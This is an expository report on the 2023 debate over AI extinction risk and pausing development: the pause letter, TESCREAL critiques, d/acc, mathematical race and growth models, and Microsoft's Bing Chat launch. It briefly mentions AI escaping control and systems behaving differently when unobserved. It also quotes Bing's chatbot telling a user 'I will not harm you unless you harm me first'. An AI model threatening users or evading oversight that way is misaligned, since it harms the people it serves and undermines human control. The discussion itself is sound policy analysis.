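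In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for any work to stop. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Microsoft's chief technology officer and a vice president at Google's centre for responsible AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

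Altman had not signed the pause letter. He may have sincerely feared extinction and believed that OpenAI could achieve nothing by stopping alone, as the Future of Life Institute supposed. Or he may have signed the statement because it required nothing of him. His signature fits either explanation, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety.

The Future of Life Institute has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The call has 134,015 signatures.

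### Why a small risk could justify delay

The safety camp can argue for delay without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even point falls to 0.075 percentage points. It falls much further for anyone who also counts the people who would never be born.

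These arguments assume that delay lowers the risk, but a pause would do so only if people learned something during it. This is why the letter specified what the labs should do with their six months, and why Yudkowsky, who thought six months would achieve very little, wanted decades.

Irreversibility also counts against Verdon's claim that the market will select for safe and obedient AI. Firms normally learn from one another's failures, but Yudkowsky objects that a fatal error on the first attempt at superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. A system might please its customers for years while it was too weak to do serious damage, so its sales would be little evidence that people could control a stronger version. A company that launches early keeps the profit but shares the risk with everyone else. Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working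 because they thought others would carry on if they quit.

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen replied that the fear of extinction is unscientific, and asked what evidence would disprove it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure of doom. Nobody can safely test the whole prediction, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a system behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. The arithmetic above also requires only a small probability of extinction, which is much easier to defend than Yudkowsky's estimate.

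Andreessen also replied that the greatest risk of AI was that China, not the West, would come to dominate it. The Future of Life Institute answered that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right about a short pause, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky's ban, which has no end date and would need China's agreement or the threat of force. Enforcing such a ban would take the sort of concentrated power that accelerationists fear more than they fear AI.

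### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

After Google, Gebru founded a research institute called DAIR. With the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now considers that view dangerous, she argued that the accelerationists and their opponents in AI safety belong together. Torres coined an acronym for the ideas behind both, TESCREAL:

- **transhumanism**, the wish to enhance human bodies and minds with technology;
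- **Extropianism**, an early transhumanist movement devoted to perpetual progress;
- **singularitarianism**, the expectation that technology, perhaps through self-improving AI, will soon advance faster than people can comprehend;
- **cosmism**, the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space;
- **Rationalism**, the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning;
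- **effective altruism**;
- **longtermism**, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that effective accelerationists and those who warn of AI catastrophe share a vision of immortality, abundance and a vast civilisation among the stars, and see superintelligent AI as the most direct way to get there. They disagree about how likely the AI is to kill everyone first. Andreessen thinks it unlikely, Yudkowsky thinks it almost certain, and the Future of Life Institute falls in between. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^58 digital people. The 1.3 billion people now in poverty seem insignificant compared with that number, and Torres fears that believers will sacrifice living people for imaginary ones.

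DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also charges that the drive for human-level AI has its roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement and has kept many of its prejudices. Torres points out that the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society, and that Bostrom once listed a decline in intelligence caused by unequal birth rates among the threats to humanity's future. This history is a reason to examine what such people mean by intelligence and whom they expect to benefit, but it has no bearing on whether an advanced AI would escape control. Some researchers whom Bristow and colleagues cite have objected that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first warned of it believed.

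In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the term describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will help decide humanity's future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares seeing this similarity to a medieval peasant noticing how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats a set of shared assumptions as one creed, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or leave Earth. Brennan also argues that many of the shocking examples are ordinary thought experiments that moral philosophers use to find the limits of a principle, and sees little evidence that anyone acts on them.

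Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. By Torres's own account, longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so nearly every longtermist qualifies. The label fits Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, better than it fits a safety engineer whose only motive is to avoid dying. Andreessen responded by adding "TESCREAList" to his Twitter profile.

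Brennan also accuses Torres of sacrificing living people, the same charge Torres makes, because Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation altogether. Brennan argues that premature babies depend on incubators and ventilators, and that economic growth has ended most extreme poverty. Accelerationists agree with Brennan on this point. Brennan concedes that Torres may have overstated their own view.

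The grouping explains the origins of DeepMind and OpenAI better than it explains the events of 2023. Torres notes that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, and that worries about superintelligence helped to inspire OpenAI. These connections don't explain why Microsoft and Google launched chatbots within days of each other, and Torres grants that both companies were pursuing profit.

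### Whether both movements are cover for business

The technology critic Molly White goes further than Torres about profit. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she calls effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over greed and inflated egos. She argues that each can justify almost anything its followers already want to do. An effective altruist can take a lucrative job at a harmful company and promise to give the money away, and an accelerationist can call any product progress. White acknowledges that some effective altruists live modestly and donate much of what they earn.

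Her best evidence concerns Andreessen. He published essays celebrating software in 2011 and urging Americans to build in 2020, both before e/acc existed, so the movement may only have given him new terms for an opinion he already held. He also had commercial reasons to repeat it in 2023, when his firm had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, technology workers were organising, and legislators were considering new rules. But people can sincerely hold beliefs that profit them, and they often choose their careers because of what they believe.

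The charge of serving corporate interests fits the safety camp less well. A pause in training would have cost the labs money, and Yudkowsky's ban would have closed much of their business. Talk of extinction could still help a company by making its products sound powerful or, as in Andreessen's story of the Baptists and bootleggers, by keeping out small rivals. Accelerationists have less reason to be embarrassed by the charge, since they believe that profit is usually a sign that a company is useful to civilisation.

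White and Torres disagree about how much these ideas matter. Torres thinks they are a central reason investors are putting billions into AI. White thinks they suit wealthy people who want to justify their choices afterwards, and have little to do with "any important decisionmaking". If White is right, companies would have behaved much the same in 2023 without e/acc.

### The distraction argument

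White also makes the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. She says promises that AI will cure every disease have the same effect, and that companies that profit from AI find both very convenient. According to Bristow and colleagues, other ethics researchers say that safety advocates have "hijacked" the conversation with regulators and funders, and are better organised and better at recruiting students.

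The argument that concern about extinction distracts from present harms has three parts, each of which could be true or false separately. Attention and money must be limited enough that giving more to one cause leaves less for another. Concern about extinction must be drawing them away from present harms, rather than from celebrity news or other worries about the future. For the companies to be responsible, they must also have encouraged the shift, because safety advocates could sincerely cause a distraction that no company planned.

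Some leading figures do rank the threat from advanced AI above present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked about the risks in Gebru's paper, called superhuman AI a more serious threat than discrimination. These remarks show what two prominent people consider most important, but not that listeners came to care less about discrimination.

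Silva and Oduro also analysed 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics, but only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a language model put each paper into a single category under definitions that assigned discrimination to ethics. A paper about racial bias would therefore rarely have counted as safety research.

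The Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint in 2023 by saying that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointing to its support for the EU's AI Act. The pause letter's first citation is the paper that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw. Researchers have since run experiments on whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias.

Accelerationists reject both sets of worries. Andreessen argued in June 2023 that AI's benefits will spread because companies earn most by selling it to as many people as possible. He also argued that rules against harmful output tend to grow into censorship by a small elite. The warning about censorship deserves an answer from anyone who wants to regulate what chatbots may say, but it does not justify biased lending software.

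### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He agreed with the accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind more capable than ours, and he did not trust that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right technologies. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential (speeding up some technologies relative to others).

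Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he says, people face constant danger until somebody powerful offers protection and never gives up control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes how better defences might work against a pandemic in 2042. Waste water monitoring catches most outbreaks early. When one gets through, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and filters have already removed much of it from buildings. If about 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, each patient infects fewer than one other person, and the outbreak dies away without compulsory lockdowns.

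His other examples include open-source vaccines and Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. He also favors zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For instance, someone could prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

Buterin thinks a decentralised version of e/acc would prevent one group from ruling everybody, but would leave people exposed to attack and do nothing to stop AI systems from taking power from humanity. He is equally wary of safety plans that put a single body in charge. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolise it, naming a different company, government or international body each time. Most respondents chose delay in all nine polls. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's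 techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency were likely to vote that way.

Buterin conceded that some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Nielsen thinks the problem is more fundamental, because countries usually describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine. AI is also hard to classify. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps the owner repair them and an intruder exploit them, so the outcome depends on who uses it first.

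Nielsen also asks who would pay. Defence is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Some investors are interested. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, advertised a start-up programme for defensive technology that covered founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000, a tiny sum compared with what companies were spending on chatbots.

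Even generous funding might not be enough if there are what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. The only protection would be for nobody to discover them, and building more defences does not prevent discovery.

Buterin found the safety camp's criticism the most compelling. It argued that if superintelligence might arrive within about five years, there is no time to build good defences first, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work. In reply, he proposed making people liable for harm they cause with AI, with some liability for the companies that build and supply it. If that proved too weak, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that would shut the hardware down unless three international bodies approved its continued use every week. They could only approve all the machines or none, so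 they could not favour one company or country. The aim was to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

A weekly veto over the world's AI hardware brings Buterin close to the pause letter and further from e/acc. Verdon argues that nobody can predict which inventions will turn out well. In 2023, Buterin could answer that he was asking engineers to choose their projects carefully, which requires no regulator. The veto is much harder to reconcile with Verdon's distrust of central control.

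### Facts, values and trust

Some of these disputes would largely disappear if the two sides agreed on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both want people to flourish, and Andreessen would be unlikely to keep describing delay as murder if he came to believe that AI would probably cause extinction. They are partly disputes about facts, including how likely AI is to escape control, whether a pause would make that less likely, and whether talk of extinction distracts people from bias, though only the last of these is easy to test.

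Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists also disagree mainly about facts, since anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it. This is only partly right. Bristow and colleagues find that safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could agree that a sum of money would either lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or end discrimination in a country's courts, and still disagree about how to spend it. Verdon's willingness to see machines succeed humans is also a matter of values, because a better estimate of when that might happen would not settle whether it would be a loss.

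The remaining disagreement is about who should make decisions about AI. The pause letter objected to leaving them to "unelected tech leaders", Verdon distrusts regulators, and Buterin distrusts any single authority. DAIR accuses the people building AI of using the language of safety to avoid accountability. Yudkowsky was prepared to rely on an alliance of nuclear powers.

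## Mathematical models of racing and of growth against risk

Some of the claims in this dispute can be modelled mathematically. The Future of Life Institute believed that labs would take more care if their rivals did too, and Andreessen argues that delay costs lives. Race models are used to work out how much care competing developers would take if each followed its own interest. Growth models are used to work out how much danger a society should accept in return for higher incomes or longer lives, usually with one planner choosing for everybody.

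### A race with one winner

Nine years before ChatGPT, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n, the number of teams;
- c, a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ;
- µ, the greatest possible capability;
- s, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger);
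- e, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Safety slows a team down, so a team with ability c and safety level s scores c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. A team can take the lead by dropping its precautions if µ is small, but ability mostly decides the race if µ is large.

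Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. It loses 0.005, because it adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and so does its rival. But as both teams cut safety, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has fallen to 0.005, which only matches the loss, so both teams stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, s settles at µ/(en), or at 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

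The chance of disaster in this example is 50%, so each team can expect a payoff of only 0.25 under the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). If both had stayed completely safe, each would have had an even chance of success, worth 0.5. Both teams would gain from a binding agreement to be careful, but neither gains from being careful alone. The Future of Life Institute saw the labs in roughly this position.

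Less enmity makes the race safer. If e is 0.5, winning matters half as much, so a small first cut in safety brings no net gain and both teams keep safety at its maximum. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams and e = 1, each wins only one race in five, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, and s falls to 0.2.

Knowledge of rivals' progress has a more surprising effect. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

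| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

To see why knowledge is dangerous, suppose everyone knows that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B only 0.5, with e = 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to certain defeat. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, so that B could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. A then wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the gap in capability were only 0.05, the chance would be 95%. With e = 0.5 and the original gap, A could keep its safety at 0.6, because B would then get as much from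 A's success as from trying to beat it.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to beat all the others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

### Firms that can watch and respond

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also had developers make a single choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, and found that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology.

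A model that lets firms change speed at any time gives a different result. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms might do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each of two firms can pause, run at full speed or choose any speed in between. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

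Four quantities are enough to follow the simplest case, where the two firms start level with each other and with safety research:

- p, the yearly growth of each firm's profit when both race;
- q, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed;
- h, the yearly risk of disaster, which stays constant while the firms are ahead of safety research;
- r, the yearly rate at which firms discount future profits.

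Racing forever is worth 1/(r − p + h) times a firm's present yearly profit, and keeping pace with safety research is worth 1/(r − qp) times that profit. If r is 15%, p is 10% and q is one half, keeping pace is worth 10 years of present profit. Racing is worth 12.5 years of profit if h is 3%, but only 7.7 if h is 8%. The two strategies are worth the same when h is 5%.

Below that level both firms race. At somewhat higher risks they may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other. A firm that paused alone would lose profit without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. When the risk is high enough, the firms stop racing, because a firm with a lead creates the danger and so gains by waiting, even if its rival never slows.

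The difference arises mainly because a careful team in Armstrong's race loses for good, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause and then speed up if a rival takes advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in second place also keeps earning money, so it still has something to lose. Shared danger alone does not explain the difference, since disaster hurts everyone in both models.

Timing also reverses the effect of information. In Armstrong's model, teams are more reckless when they can see that the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms find it harder to keep pace with each other when each can hide its latest systems for a while, because one that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. For policy, this means that openness about capabilities helps firms that can respond to what they learn, but may do harm if each firm decides only once.

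### Jones on how much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones considers whether a careful society would want to build the AI at all, which neither race model does. In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), society chooses T, the number of years for which it runs an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g per year, and each year carries a risk d of extinction. Over T years, consumption therefore grows by a factor of e^(gT) and the probability of survival is e^(−dT), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

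The choice also depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American estimates are about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption per person, so Jones sets v at 6. Running the AI for one more year brings a gain of g and an expected loss of d × v, the risk of extinction times the value of what people would lose. If g is 10% and d is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, which is less than the gain, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile.

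As people become richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when v reaches g/d, which here is 10. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case v rises by g each year, and the best stopping time is

T = 1/d − v/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years.

By then people would be about 55 times richer if they survived, and the chance that everyone had died would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Jones reports these figures. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If d is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, so society should never switch the AI on. It should also never do so if d stays at 1% but AI adds only 5% growth a year.

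It is also sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this by risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so people have 6 now and could never have more than 7 however rich they became. Then v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth that takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%. This calculation also agrees with Jones's results.

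The second model adds longer lives. AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's discount rate, the future without AI has a value of 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the value rises to about 342, which justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the value rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%.

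| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, growth only | Largest acceptable risk, growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% if lifespans did not increase. On these assumptions, a cure for cancer is a much better argument for taking chances with AI than a larger economy, though Andreessen's case for speed relies on both.

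Jones wanted to show which assumptions matter, not to recommend a policy, and called the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows. By Jones's reasoning, the poor should also accept more risk than the rich, because they have more to gain from extra consumption.

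Jones also left out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow a pause. After a correction to the code in August 2025, pausing was sometimes the best choice in the extended model.

### Whether faster growth can lower the total risk

Jones assumes that society is safe if it leaves AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world already endangered by nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They define the hazard rate as the chance of catastrophe in a given period, and assume it depends on how advanced technology is. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the probability that civilisation survives is e^(−X).

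Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year before it reaches safety. If the passage takes 50 years, X is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the chance rises to 88%. If technology stopped halfway, the hazard would never end, and the chance of surviving 500 years would be about 8%. Speed helps here because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

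But if no higher level of technology is safe, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are still hopeful because richer societies give up more for safety. In their second model, people can consume a share x of what technology makes possible and give up the rest to reduce the danger. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much restraint reduces it.

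If α is 1 and β is 2, a fourfold rise in A quadruples the hazard rate when x does not change. But if people lower x from 1 to 0.4, they still consume 1.6 times as much as before, and the hazard rate is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 of its old level. Early on, when people are poor, they prefer to consume nearly everything, so the hazard rate rises. Later it falls, and its path forms an upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward.

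This is the most careful argument for acceleration in the literature, but it depends on two large assumptions. One is that danger comes from having a technology rather than from inventing it. If each of ten inventions carries a 1% risk of catastrophe when someone first tries it, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90% whether they take ten years or a hundred. Many fears about superintelligence are about risks that come with the invention itself. If running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster increases the total risk.

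The other assumption is that protection keeps up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time rather than with technology, so the hazard rate after t years is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, then X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A world where AI companies accelerate and safety researchers cannot would fit this counterexample.

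*Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the point about time. When developers replace each AI system twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use that system for safety work. Spending less time at each level reduces exposure but also limits how much researchers can learn.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They do not claim that faster growth is always safer, though some readers have interpreted the paper that way. The business site 2PM concluded in *Strategy* (2026) that risk "is outrun" and never reduced by waiting, although it quotes a passage from the paper describing conditions in which faster growth increases the danger.

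The Kuznets curve also depends on someone choosing x for everyone. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, includes the objection that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly allows that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from turning down. If competitors behave as they do in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, wealth alone will not bring safety, because each competitor would rather spend its money on winning.

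### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers accelerationists support from a surprising source, since Bostrom's earlier work helped make extinction from AI a respectable worry. The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability P then increases life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any P below 97%.

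Few people would have to choose between now and never, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07%. Let k be the yearly rate at which safety research reduces P. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when P has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during the year and lose the long life that a launch would have given them. If P starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach 19%.

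The best delay depends heavily on how fast safety research moves and on how much people care about the distant future. For a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, all future years count equally | Best delay, future years discounted by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | never launch |
| 1% | none | 29.1 years |
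| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Without discounting, very slow progress favours an immediate launch, because waiting achieves so little. Discounting can reverse this because it lowers the value of centuries of extra life, most of them far in the future, but barely changes the weight given to the risk of dying soon.

The formula greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay of a year or two, because it assumes a steady death rate of 2.5% a year. In a world of 8 billion, that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Forty years is a fair average of remaining life, but most people alive today will die towards the end of that time.

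A larger objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom notes his own 2003 argument that very long delays could be right if future generations count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2026 paper, a critic expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow moral view all things considered. Häggström called its accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

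Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than a reader might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then pausing before its full release, often for a few months to a little over a year. Researchers could make faster progress then because they would have the real system to study. He warns that a badly planned pause might drive the work into secret or military projects, or come so early that people would refuse a later one.

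This plan needs a developer that can stop at the most valuable moment. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use up its lead on extra precautions, but notes that strong competition makes this harder. The pause he wants would therefore come when the teams in Armstrong's model have the most to gain from cheating, unless they could watch each other as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

### From the models to real companies

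None of these models measures what a company did in 2023. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down, but a study of displacement has to find out whether they did. A safety test may cause no delay if engineers run it while others finish the product. A manager has to choose between safety and speed only when the test would delay the release, for example by taking a month after the product is ready.

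Seeing companies race would also not be enough to tell which model fits them. When Microsoft and Google announced chatbots within days of each other in February 2023, they may have been cutting precautions that they would rather have kept. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also race when the danger is small, and they lose nothing by it. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what the companies believed about the risk and what they would have done without a rival.

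The models also deal with catastrophes that would harm the developer along with everyone else. That shared danger stops Armstrong's teams from abandoning all precautions. A team that lost nothing from a harm, as a lender may lose nothing from biased software, would have no reason to slow down to prevent it. The pressure to neglect AI ethics could therefore be stronger than the pressure to neglect AI safety, unless customers, courts or employees made the company lose from the harm too.

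## Case reports from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic

In the race models, precautions slow a developer down, so pressure from rivals leads it to drop some. The first evidence on whether this happened in 2023 came from reporters, who talked to unhappy staff at Microsoft and Google and obtained some of their emails and recordings. Reporters learned much less from Meta and almost nothing from Anthropic, where the main source is the company itself.

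### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nadella had already decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to an April 2023 New York Times investigation that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The reporters drew on internal documents and on 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google.

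Microsoft's own account, *The new Bing* (2023), describes months of testing. In late summer 2022, staff from Microsoft and OpenAI began probing GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, without added safeguards to find out what harmful answers it would give. A team of experts then attacked the chatbot itself over many rounds before anyone outside could use it. At launch, people had to join a waiting list.

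Some employees doubted that Microsoft should build the Bing chatbot at all. Around May 2022, ethicists and others warned in several documents that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a program that sometimes made things up. Three people involved said that ethics staff could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts across the company had worked on Bing and that key people did have access to the training data.

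A week after the launch demonstration, the programmer Willison (2023) noted in *Bing* that it had been full of errors. By then early users were posting much stranger conversations, including one in which the chatbot wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot also got financial calculations wrong and failed basic questions about what year it was.

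Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for "social entertainment". On 17 February it limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, as Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* reported. The following week Microsoft raised the session limit to six and said it intended to raise it further.

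A visible fault embarrassed the company, which restricted its product ten days after the launch, while Google was still preparing to release Bard. This somewhat supports Andreessen's claim that competition makes sellers careful about faults customers can see. The ethics staff still worried about less visible harms. After the launch, they wrote that people might come to depend on the chatbot, believe its mistakes or take it for a human.

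Microsoft wanted to beat its rivals. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, one of its technology executives, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product usually wins. The email shows one executive's attitude, but he wrote it a month after Bing's chatbot launched, so it doesn't explain the launch date.

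Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI guidelines. None of these reports identifies a required review that Microsoft skipped for the February launch, although a former OpenAI employee later said Microsoft had skipped one for a test of GPT-4 in India. Competition explains the hurry well, but the case that speed displaced ethics and safety is incomplete, because nobody has shown which precaution Microsoft would have taken with more time.

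### The end of Microsoft's ethics and society team

On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the last members of its ethics and society team that it was eliminating the team. The team showed product designers how to apply the responsible AI principles that other parts of the company wrote. A former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that designers would read the principles and say they did not know how the principles applied.

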